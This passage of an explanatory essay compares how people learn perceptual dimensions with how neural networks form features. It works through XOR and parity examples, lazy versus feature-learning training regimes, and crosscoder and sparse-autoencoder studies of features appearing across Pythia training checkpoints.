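This is surprising because the 45-degree task is more like the original one. With 16 evenly spaced faces, a 45-degree turn moves 4 faces to the other side of the boundary and leaves 12 grouped as before. A 90-degree turn moves 8, so the old grouping doesn't help. Attention should also make the 45-degree task easier. Suppose training doubles the perceived size of differences along the direction relevant to the original task. A step of length 1 in the direction needed for the 45-degree task then has a perceived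 length of √(½ + 2), or about 1.58, while a step in the direction needed for the 90-degree task still has a perceived length of 1.

The result makes sense if people had divided the variation into a part that mattered and a part that did not. The 90-degree task uses the part they had learned to ignore, while the 45-degree task uses a mixture, so they would have to recombine the two parts. Soto and Ashby recount that the advantage did not appear when the faces varied in features that people can already separate fairly well, such as the shapes of the eyes and mouth.

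People may instead have learned that the category boundaries in this experiment tend to line up with certain axes, without any change in how they see the faces. Jones and Goldstone (2013) mention this possibility in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, citing work by Austerweil and Griffiths. The transfer scores alone can't rule it out.

The outcome also depends on how experimenters build the space. Folstein, Gauthier and Palmeri (2012) compared the kind of space that Goldstone and Steyvers used with one in which the four parents sit at the corners of a square and every other face is a blend of all four. Learning categories made people more sensitive to the relevant dimension in the first kind of space but not in the blended one. A little algebra suggests why. In the formula above, raising a by a small amount always adds the same change, a multiple of B − A, whatever the value of c. With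 the simplest rule for blending from the corners,

face(a, c) = (1 − a)(1 − c)A + a(1 − c)B + (1 − a)cC + acD

and raising a adds a multiple of (1 − c)(B − A) + c(D − C). Along the bottom edge, where c is 0, the face moves from A towards B. Along the top edge it moves from C towards D, which may be an entirely different change. There is no single visible property for people to isolate, even though the experimenter's diagram has two neat axes.

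### What determines the second dimension

In the rotation experiment, people seemed to acquire a dimension they had never needed for the task. Jones and Goldstone asked how people arrived at it. People might have learned the direction at right angles to the trained one, or the direction whose values were uncorrelated with it across the objects they had seen. When the objects lie on a circle, these are the same direction, so the earlier result could not distinguish between the two explanations.

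Jones and Goldstone arranged the objects in a slanted ellipse instead, which put the uncorrelated direction at 60 degrees to the trained one. With colours, people scored 81.3% on a new task that used the perpendicular direction and 74.6% on one that used the uncorrelated direction. With faces, the scores were 79.8% and 76.1%, though only 20 people took part.

A right angle is defined only in a space that already has distances and angles, so Jones and Goldstone concluded that most of the structure is in place before training and that learning only picks out a set of axes within it. This counts against the idea that differentiation builds a dimension from nothing.

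Contrary to this pattern, some people whose new task was also at 60 degrees scored 81.3%, as high as those with a perpendicular task. Their new task happened to use the direction in which the training colours had varied most. A further experiment with 40 people supported the idea that people pick up this direction without feedback. When the training faces varied most along a direction clockwise of the one needed later, people's errors on the later task implied a boundary tilted 11.2 degrees clockwise, and when that direction was anticlockwise, the tilt was 13.5 degrees anticlockwise. The axes people use therefore depend partly on how the things they see vary and partly on the categories they have to learn.

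### Shapes that training did not split

The strongest evidence against differentiation comes from Op de Beeck and colleagues, who used outlines instead of faces. One set consisted of bent ellipses that varied in thickness and curvature. The others were closed outlines built from several waves, and they varied in the heights of two of those waves. There is no evidence that the visual system breaks shapes down into such waves.

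They first tested which dimensions people could separate. Six people looked for a target shape among two kinds of distractor. If vision registers thickness and curvature separately, the search should be easier when one dimension is enough to pick out the target than when people need both. Needing only one dimension made the search easier for the ellipses, but made no difference for either set of wave shapes. A control experiment showed that the overall similarity of the shapes could not explain this.

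Next, 108 students learned categories for about an hour and took a same-different test the following day. With the ellipses, students became better at telling shapes apart along the dimension that had mattered for the categories, relative to the other dimension. With the wave shapes, it made no difference which dimension had mattered. Students had learned the wave categories less well (76% correct by the end, against 91% for the ellipses), so they may not have grasped which dimension was relevant.

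To deal with this, the last experiment had five hour-long training sessions, with harder ellipses and an extra set of simple wave shapes. People now averaged 87% or 88% correct in training on all three sets. Their sensitivity to the wave shapes improved on both dimensions, while the gain with the ellipses was specific to the relevant dimension. Only six people trained on each set, and gains with the wave shapes were slightly but not significantly larger on the relevant dimension, so a small amount of splitting could have gone unnoticed. It would still have to be much smaller than with the ellipses, because the effect of relevance differed significantly between the two kinds of shape.

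Op de Beeck and colleagues point out that their test differed from Goldstone and Steyvers's, which may explain why people learned to separate the dimensions of faces but not those of wave shapes. Goldstone and Steyvers looked for transfer from one categorization task to another, whereas Op de Beeck and colleagues looked for an effect on same-different judgments of shapes shown for 150 milliseconds. Several people said they had categorized the complicated outlines by whether they looked like an angel or a rabbit, but nobody described the same-different task that way. Differentiation may therefore occur at a later stage, when people interpret what they see, without changing the visual encoding.

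That explanation rests partly on people's reports of their own strategies, which are weak evidence. Soto and Ashby also report that Hockema, Blair and Goldstone (2005) did find signs of differentiation with wave shapes of this kind, using a different training procedure.

### Testing separability directly

Better transfer after a 90-degree rotation suggests that certain directions have become special, but such directions can still be integral, as brightness and saturation are. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* notes that nobody had confirmed, with a test such as Garner's, that Goldstone and Steyvers's face dimensions were separable after training.

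Soto and Ashby ran such a test. They trained one group to categorize blended faces over three sessions of 648 trials each. That group and an untrained group then did a Garner task in which the relevant dimension was the trained one and the irrelevant dimension was new to both groups. Irrelevant variation lowered the untrained group's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and the trained group's by 0.2. It also slowed the untrained group by 23 milliseconds and the trained group by 3, but that difference between the groups was not quite significant.

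Soto and Ashby excluded people who never reached 75% correct, which removed 14 of the 30 untrained people and 2 of the 19 trained ones. Dropping the weakest untrained people probably makes the benefit of training look smaller, but it also means the remaining groups are no longer directly comparable.

People might also have learned a better way of deciding, without seeing the faces any differently. The second experiment tried to separate these possibilities. Four faces flashed up for 34 milliseconds each, and people had to identify which one they had seen. The analysis treats perception as noisy, so that the same face produces a slightly different impression every time. If X is the impression along the trained dimension, this dimension counts as separable when

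P(X | a, c₁) = P(X | a, c₂)

for every a, meaning that a change in c does not shift or widen the spread of impressions along a. The model fits people's decision rules separately. The untrained group clearly violated the equation, while the trained group showed no significant violation. The new dimension remained inseparable in both groups, which counts against a general benefit of practice with blended faces.

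So training seems to change how people perceive at least some dimensions. A more sensitive analysis of the Garner task still found violations of separability in both groups, so the trained dimension did not become completely separable. Soto and Ashby also distinguish this change from the creation of new features in the sense of Schyns and colleagues, which is supposed to increase what a person can represent.

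### Whether splitting creates a feature

Before training, people could already see the differences these experiments relied on. When Op de Beeck and colleagues asked untrained people to rate the similarity of wave shapes, the ratings reproduced the shapes' two-dimensional arrangement quite faithfully. The visual system was encoding both kinds of variation, but not along the experimenters' axes. The human evidence therefore fits best with learning that picks out an axis in a space people already have.

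Such learning reveals a direction that the system already encoded, but it can still create a feature, if a feature means a unit the system uses. Nobody can list all the candidate directions beforehand, because a plane contains infinitely many. Two numbers are enough to identify every face in the space, before and after training, but they don't determine which directions a person will learn to use.

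As with the weight-zero problem, behaviour can't show what was encoded before training, but a network's activations can. Suppose a layer of a neural network encodes two properties, a and c, as

a·(1, 0) + c·(½, √3/2)

Reading along (1, 0) gives a + c/2, which mixes the two properties. But a weighted sum with weights (1, −1/√3) gives exactly a, because the contributions of c cancel. The network can learn to separate the properties by changing only how later layers read this one. A dictionary fitted beforehand might then need no new entries. (Latents can also split because someone trains a larger dictionary, in which case the network has learned nothing.)

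If the effect of a on the activations depends on c, as in the blended face space, there may be no weighted sum that recovers a for every value of c, in which case the layer itself would have to change. To find out which case holds, a researcher could fit a linear probe for a at some values of c and test it at others, both before and after training. The layer already had the property if the probe works before training, and training created it there if the probe works only afterwards.

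Op de Beeck and colleagues proposed a similar measurement for brains. Some neurons prefer different heights of one wave depending on the height of another. If training separates the two dimensions in the visual system, these preferences should stop depending on the other wave's height. In 2003, they knew of no evidence that training had this effect on visual neurons.

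## Small networks that learn XOR and parity

Fodor's argument, which Braisby and Franks used against the Martian cells experiments, would rule out new basic features in any system that learns. Neural networks are good for testing it because a reader can work through a small one by hand.

### Why primitive concepts seem unlearnable

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) trace how the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the argument from 1975 onwards. Fodor thought people learn concepts by forming hypotheses and testing them against examples. Suppose people see some objects labelled "dax" and have to work out what a dax is. They might try "small", then "red", then "small or red", and keep whichever fits. But to test "small or red", they must already be able to think of things as small or red. The examples change how strongly people believe each hypothesis, but the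 hypotheses have to come from somewhere else.

People can at least assemble complex concepts from simpler ones, as when "x lifts y" becomes "x causes y to go up". Primitive concepts have no such definition, so a learner could state a hypothesis about one only by using that very concept. Fodor concluded that people cannot learn primitive concepts, and that learning never increases what a mind can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language: no program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before. In 1981 Fodor added that almost every attempt to define ordinary words in simpler terms had failed, which would make even "carburetor" primitive and therefore innate. (Fodor admitted to not being convinced either.)

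According to *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), Fodor's argument overlooks luck. People sometimes do by luck what they can't do at will, so a mind that generates hypotheses at random may hit on one it could not have produced deliberately. That seems right, but a random generator can still produce only a certain range of hypotheses, and Fodor could reply that this range is innate. A sympathetic blog post, *fodor on concepts* (2013), summarizes the argument as "no induction without a hypothesis space".

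It is not obvious that neural networks can form new basic features. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, a network's structure determines which weight settings are possible, and training only selects among them.

### Networks that add units

Some psychologists tried to avoid this problem by letting the network grow. *Learning, Development, and Nativism* (Sirois and Shultz, 1999) compares two networks that learn XOR. One starts with hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. The other uses cascade-correlation and starts with the inputs connected directly to the output. No setting of the weights on those connections gives XOR, so the error soon stops falling. The method then adds a hidden unit, trains it to track the remaining error, and goes back to adjusting the output weights. The added unit makes a solution possible, and the network learns XOR.

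Sirois and Shultz accept that Fodor's argument holds for the first network because, as Quartz showed in 1993, a network of fixed structure cannot learn anything that its weights and units cannot represent. They think the argument does not apply to the growing network. They also report that, on a task in which children predict which way a balance will tip, growing networks reached the last stage of children's development, where the answers follow the rule of weight times distance, while fixed networks never settled there reliably. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, defended a similar picture of the brain. As Sirois and Shultz summarise it, the growth of new synapses matters more than the pruning of an early surplus.

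Fodor would probably answer that the rule for adding units is itself built in. The rule determines every network that cascade-correlation could grow, so the hypothesis space is larger than the starting network suggests but still exists before training. Marcus (1998), in *Can connectionism save constructivism*, made the related complaint that other network models of the time depended on representations the modeller had assumed, and that in simulations they failed to derive abstract representations nobody had built in.

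The two sides may be talking about different things. Rule and Piantadosi report Rey's distinction between what a system could in principle come to express and what it can express as it currently functions. Adding a unit by a fixed rule increases what a network can currently express without changing what it could come to express. What it can currently express is what matters to an auditor, because a feature dictionary is supposed to list what a network represents now.

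### XOR by hand

The earlier formula for XOR amounts to a network of fixed structure with two hidden units. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit computes nothing new, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative and so passes through the ReLU unchanged. The second outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which no weighted sum of the inputs can do. Its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) total 1 and those for (1, 0) and (0, 1) total 0, whereas a weighted sum would give equal totals. Cascade-correlation can solve XOR with one hidden unit because its inputs also connect directly to the output, and those connections can supply x₁ + x₂.

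But the network may have had something like h₂ before training. Here is a hidden unit with arbitrary weights:

u = ReLU(0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.2)

Its values for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.1, so the two totals are 1.1 and 0.9. That slight difference is enough, because 8x₁ + 3x₂ − 10u equals XOR on all four inputs. A network could therefore learn XOR without changing u, by giving it a large weight. As in the weight-zero problem, nobody could tell from the answers alone whether training had built a detector for "both" or amplified a difference that was already there by chance.

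### Training that leaves the features alone

Theorists have worked out when each of these happens. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on input x, where θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their initial values. As long as the weights stay close to where they started, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

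f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) gⱼ(x), where gⱼ(x) = ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θⱼ

Each gⱼ is a function of the input that measures how much the output would change if weight j increased slightly from its initial value. These functions depend only on the initial weights, so training cannot alter them. Training changes only their multipliers, θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ, so all learning is feature weighting. The network then behaves as a weighted sum of fixed features, one per weight.

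*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gave the name "lazy training" to learning in which a network's features hardly change, and showed that it results from the scale of the network's output. If the output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce a given change in the output. The first-order term of that change still contributes about α × 1/α, or 1, while the second-order term, which reflects changes in the features, contributes only about α × 1/α², or 1/α. When α is large enough, the error can fall to zero with almost no change in the features.

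Width can have the same effect. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden units and divides the total by √m. If each unit changes by δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by √m·δ, so each unit has to change by only about 1/√m to change the output by about 1. In a very wide network, that change is tiny. If the network divides by m instead, the output changes by δ, so the units have to change substantially no matter how many there are. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this second case the rich or feature-learning regime, and say it is now widely accepted that even infinitely wide networks can learn features.

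Large initial weights also favour the lazy regime, since multiplying every weight of a two-layer ReLU network without offsets by 10 multiplies its output by 100. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) lists two other influences from earlier research: the relative size of the initial weights in different layers and their effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions they span). Learning rates (step sizes) matter too. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) associates richer learning with inner layers that learn quickly compared with the output weights.

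Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, though the error still fell. Chizat and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 100-dimensional inputs and found that lazy networks, whose weights barely move during training, did worse on new inputs. Their image-recognition networks also got worse as they became lazier, which suggests that lazy training doesn't explain why such networks normally succeed.

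*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes that lazy networks learn no features. Each unit's change shrinks toward zero as the width grows, but the changes add up across units, and some features defined over many units do change. Simon and colleagues hold that feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations for a given input change, which they do not in the infinitely wide lazy limit. The functions gⱼ stay the same under either definition, so the limits on what they can express still apply.

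The two regimes also differ in how well they generalise, which Hummel and Kellman's argument about squares suggested testing. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes networks trained on a continuous version of XOR with one region of the inputs held out. Only the feature-learning networks gave correct answers in that region. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks judged whether two symbols were the same. Feature-learning networks reached the best possible accuracy after training on enough symbols. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but the number of training symbols they needed could grow with the square of the input's dimension. Marcus thought such networks could not derive abstract relations like sameness, so this result counts against the strongest version of his complaint.

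### Three relevant bits out of thirty

XOR on two inputs is too easy to show the limits of fixed features, since a random unit can be enough to solve it. A harder version is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose each input has 30 random bits and the label is the parity of three of them, but the learner does not know which three. There are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 possible sets of three.

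If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of three bits is their product, up to sign. When we multiply two different parities, the shared bits cancel, leaving the product of the bits that appear in only one of them. That product averages to zero over all inputs, so the 4,060 parities are orthogonal, or at right angles to one another.

Now choose any 406 features before seeing the labels. Their weighted sums form a space with at most 406 dimensions. Let u₁, u₂, … be functions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span this space, and let φᵢ be one of the parities. The features capture the following share of φᵢ:

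Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, φᵢ⟩²

where ⟨uⱼ, φᵢ⟩ is the average of uⱼ × φᵢ over all inputs. Because the parities are orthogonal, the squared overlaps of any one uⱼ with all 4,060 of them add up to at most 1. The shares of all the parities together therefore come to at most 406, and the average share is at most 406/4,060, or 10%.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives the general version. A method with fixed features needs at least (1 − ε)N features to reduce its average error on N orthogonal functions to a fraction ε. Reducing the average error on these parities to 10% therefore takes at least 3,654 features. The same bound applies to the number of training examples in kernel methods, which build their answer from one fixed function per example. It holds even if the learner chooses the examples, as long as it does so before seeing any labels. Yet in principle,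 20 random examples would almost always be enough to identify the right three bits, because each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates.

A network that has found the right bits needs only three hidden units. If s is the sum of those bits, each written as 0 or 1, then

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Connected to all 30 bits, this network has 90 input weights, 3 output weights and 4 offsets. In the lazy regime it would have 97 fixed features, which capture at most 2.4% of a parity on average.

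In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks of this width on this problem. With a suitable learning rate and at least 16 examples per step, the networks reached 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 attempts. Barak and colleagues conclude that these networks were outside the lazy regime, because fitting all such parities with fixed features would take a far larger network.

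A fixed vocabulary could still work if it included all 4,060 parities in advance, or a hidden layer wide enough to approximate them, because the learner would then only have to weight them. So the bound does not prove that a learner must create features, but it does show how large a fixed set has to be. For the parity of 10 bits out of 30, the fixed set would need about 30 million features to capture nearly everything, while ten hidden units are enough for a network that can find the right bits.

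### How gradient descent finds the bits

Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network trained by gradient descent learned parities of two to four bits out of as many as 30. The error usually stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. Gradient descent looks poorly suited to finding the right bits because the parities are orthogonal. A guess with two of three bits right agrees with the label only half the time, the same as a guess with none right.

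The networks do not appear to have been searching at random. If they had been, a few runs should have finished very early, but none did in a million trials. Adding hidden units should also have kept speeding up the search, but beyond a certain width it made little difference.

Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the first gradient, and a small example shows how it works. Take five bits, each +1 or −1, with a label that is the product of two of them. Start with one ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, so that it is on whenever most of the bits are +1. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of

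xᵢ × label × (1 if the unit is on, otherwise 0)

If bit i is relevant, it cancels its own copy in the label and leaves only the other relevant bit. The average is 3/16, because a single bit correlates fairly well with the majority. If bit i is irrelevant, a product of three bits remains, and the average has a magnitude of only 1/16. The two relevant weights therefore move three times as far as the others in the first step. This gap shrinks as the number of bits grows, so detecting it takes more examples.

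This is hard to describe as hypothesis testing, because training never compares one candidate set of bits with another. It changes all the weights slightly, and the useful changes build up. Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them, for instance from a bump on the head, but in such cases the evidence does not support what they acquire. In the network, the labels determine which feature emerges. Before training, the unit's activation depends only on how many bits are +1, so it does not distinguish the relevant bits from the others.

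*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) compares building the right feature with having the candidates ready in advance. With a single unit that reads every bit, one sufficiently precise measurement of the gradient can reveal which bits are relevant to any parity of a given small size. Alternatively, a network can contain a small subnetwork for every set of bits that has one fewer bit than the parity. For a parity of three bits out of 30, this means a subnetwork for every pair of bits, or 1,305 units in total, but the precision needed does not depend on the total number of bits. A large stock of ready-made features can therefore reduce the precision a network needs.

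Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe how features appear one after another in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every hidden unit is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant unit gradually turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error, and grows much more slowly than it turns. When one grows large enough to affect the output, the error drops, the active units readjust, and the remaining dormant units start to turn towards directions that correlate with the error that is left. In networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), this account predicts that features appear in order of how much they contribute to the answer, as they do in experiments. Kunin and colleagues prove that their description becomes exact for one simple type of network as the initial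 weights approach zero, but they have no general proof.

The process closely resembles cascade-correlation, where each new unit also learns to track the remaining error. So a network with a fixed number of units can behave much like one that adds them. The process differs from raising the weight of an existing feature from zero, because a dormant unit's input weights have to turn in the right direction before the unit carries the feature at all.

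### What the architecture leaves open

A network may also fail to learn a function that it could represent. Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs can express any parity if they are wide enough, but *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that gradient methods fail to teach them some parities. The difficulty increases very quickly with the number of relevant bits.

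More data, larger networks and longer training do not always improve accuracy. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained plain layered networks and small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on parities of about half the bits in each input. The plain networks improved steadily with more data. The transformers sometimes did worse with more distinct examples, because they fitted the larger training set too slowly to finish within the fixed number of steps. In one comparison, doubling the width setting and the number of steps while raising the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000 lowered the accuracy. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain networks and used different training settings, so differences between the two types may not be due to architecture alone.

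The rest of the data also affects which features a network learns. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) considers inputs in which a simpler feature also predicts the XOR label. When this shortcut is as reliable as possible, it suppresses the learning of XOR, even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. Preliminary results suggest that with a less reliable shortcut, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually also learns XOR, using a separate group of units. However, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) finds that a ReLU network sometimes learns the XOR solution to a task that a weighted sum of the inputs could solve.

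Fodor is therefore right that a network's architecture fixes the set of functions it could compute under some setting of its weights, and that training does not enlarge this set. Even a growing network has such a set, if we count everything its growth rule could produce. But the initial weights, the data and the course of training determine which of these functions the network will represent and use. The three-unit network could compute any of the 4,060 parities, yet before training its hidden units barely represent any of them, and afterwards its output computes just one.

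## Features that appear while a language model is trained

In the parity experiments, Barak and colleagues knew in advance which feature a successful network had to build. Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model will build, so researchers have to find them and work out when each one appeared. They can do this for models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Pythia models, which were built for research, have 154 checkpoints each, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000.

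SAEs trained from different random starts learn partly different dictionaries. This complicates the obvious method of finding new features, which is to fit a separate SAE to each checkpoint and look for latents with no earlier counterpart. A latent may lack a counterpart because the SAEs started differently, even if the model formed no new feature.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method to find features shared across layers or models, in a 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied it to training.

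Every checkpoint reads the same text. Let aₜ(x) be the activation of checkpoint t on input x. The encoder adds up information from all the checkpoints to get one list of strengths,

f(x) = ReLU(Σₜ Wₜ aₜ(x) + c),

and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

âₜ(x) = bₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢₜ

In the basic version, training makes this quantity small on average:

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢₜ‖

Latent i has one strength, fᵢ, for each input but a separate arrow, dᵢₜ, for each checkpoint. An arrow can have any length, and its length ‖dᵢₜ‖ is called the decoder norm. If checkpoint t has no trace of the feature, a long arrow there would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore read the decoder norm as a measure of how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. Only the relative sizes of a latent's norms across checkpoints are meaningful,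 because doubling fᵢ and halving all its arrows changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

Ge and colleagues checked this reading against linear probes and found that the norm works as a measure of strength. But a near-zero norm is better evidence that a feature is absent than a small positive norm is that it is present. For example, one of their latents fires on "of" in phrases like "with the help of". An early checkpoint that represents only the word "of" would still have a positive norm for this latent, because its activations on those inputs all reflect that word.

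### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's checkpoints, 20 of them from before training step 10,000. They fitted crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 latents to a middle layer of Pythia-160M. They also fitted one with 32,768 latents to a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These mostly fired on particular tokens (words or pieces of words). The others began to grow around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually. The same turning point appeared in two more Pythia-160M models with different initial weights, and in a GPT-2 model.

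In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which fire when a token recurs and help predict the token that followed it last time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because a network can't look up what followed a token unless it has recorded which token preceded each one.

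By the time the new latents appear, the model's error is already close to what it could achieve by matching the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Predicting from pair frequencies requires only the identity of the current token, which even random weights preserve. The early stage may therefore need little more than feature weighting, and new features may form once that stops helping. Ge and colleagues likewise divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

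They also report that most features turn sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. This may be weak evidence that training reworks old features, because the measurement covers emergent latents, whose norms are small before that step, and their early directions may be mostly noise. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence of reworking, because the features are clearly present by then.

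### Which features the network needs

A latent could appear without the network using it. To test for use, Ge and colleagues gave Pythia-160M sentences such as "The teachers near the desk", which should continue with "are" and not "is". They estimated how much each latent contributes to the model's preference for the right verb. In its simplest form, the estimate at checkpoint t is

fᵢ(x) · (dᵢₜ · g),

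where g is the gradient, the direction in activation space that increases the preference fastest. (They actually averaged gradients over several points and compared each sentence with its singular or plural twin.)

Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked latents disrupted the model's performance, while removing random ones had far less effect. Keeping only a few dozen top latents generally restored performance, but they were necessary and not sufficient for a harder task in which the model has to work out who receives an object.

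The latents that mattered for agreement also changed over time. A latent for plural nouns came first, followed by latents that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. So the network seems to have gained features needed for the task, and then its way of doing the task kept changing.

Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints at a time in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Their crosscoders had 16,384 latents. For each latent they estimated the effect Eₜ of removing it on the model's choice of verb at checkpoint t, and then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

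|Eₜ| / Σₛ |Eₛ|

Here are the shares for some latents in Pythia, at checkpoints trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the latent responds to | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
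| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same. But the preposition latent has almost all its effect at the final checkpoint, and the compound-noun latent has lost its effect by then. As with the Martian cells, performance can stay steady while the features behind it change.

However, a share of zero does not prove that a feature was absent. In the formula above, the estimate is zero if the arrow has no length, but also if the arrow is at right angles to g, which means the feature is present but does not affect the choice. This is the weight-zero problem again, but here researchers can solve it by also checking the decoder norm. The best evidence for a new feature is a latent whose decoder norm is near zero early in training and whose removal later harms the model's performance.

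The readout can also make a feature seem to form later than it does. The readout is the table of weights that turns a language model's last activations into predictions, and the model has to learn it too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took Pythia-1B's activations at training step 1,000 for "The keys to the cabinet". The model preferred "is" with the readout from that step, but "are" with the final readout and the same activations. Linear probes confirmed that the activations encoded whether the subject was plural before the model's answers showed it.

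He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights and found that these weights reorganize between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, or roughly steps 570 to 1,570. This period overlaps with the turning point, so causal tests at around those steps may date some features too late. Decoder norms in a middle layer don't depend on the readout in this way, and the preposition latent gains its influence long after the readout has reorganized.

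### How a latent for "firm" changed

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed individual latents by a different method. They trained an SAE on the activations of Pythia-410M at step 0, then used each checkpoint's SAE as the starting point for the next, so each latent keeps its number through to the end of training.

Latent 20242 responds to the word "firm". At step 0 it fired on the word in any sense, as in "hold firm", "a firm threat" and "oil firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples still included a firm mattress alongside brokerage and landscape design firms. By the end of training, its strongest examples all referred to companies, mostly law firms.

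This feature developed from an existing one when a detector for a word became a detector for one of its meanings, which resembles differentiation in people. A dictionary fitted at step 0 would have an entry for this latent, but the entry's label would later become wrong.

Still, the network may have formed a separate feature for companies, and the latent may have shifted to it. Starting each SAE from the previous one makes latents more likely to persist, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a latent can drift from one feature to another. They also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern, so the order of fitting probably doesn't explain it. This result doesn't show whether any particular latent drifted.

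Other latents are better candidates for new features. Some fired on an incoherent mixture of inputs at first and later came to represent a concept, such as user authentication. For each latent, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly at the end of training. At every checkpoint, they measured how similar the network's activations on those inputs were, compared with random inputs. The similarity was high from the start for latents that respond to a single token, but started lower and rose gradually for latents that respond to a concept. Because this measurement does not rely on the early dictionaries, the gradual rise suggests that the network itself learned to group the inputs. A latent's direction often continued to drift after its meaning had settled.

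Ge and colleagues found cases where a new latent appears for a concept the model already represented. Three latents in their largest dictionary fire on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept among more latents, but almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. Before calling a feature new, a researcher should check whether another latent represented the same concept earlier.

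Features can also seem to broaden. In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues found that early latents were often specific to one language, such as a detector for the English word "that". By the final checkpoint, languages written in Latin script shared considerably more of their ten most important latents for verb agreement. They interpret this as single-language features merging. The overlap would look the same if new multilingual features had replaced the old ones, so it is only weak evidence that existing features were reworked.

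### Latents in untrained networks

The latents present at step 0 are a problem because they can be easy to interpret even though the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used several versions of each model: the trained model, the model at step 0, and the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. One randomized version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, with new noise every time the token occurred.

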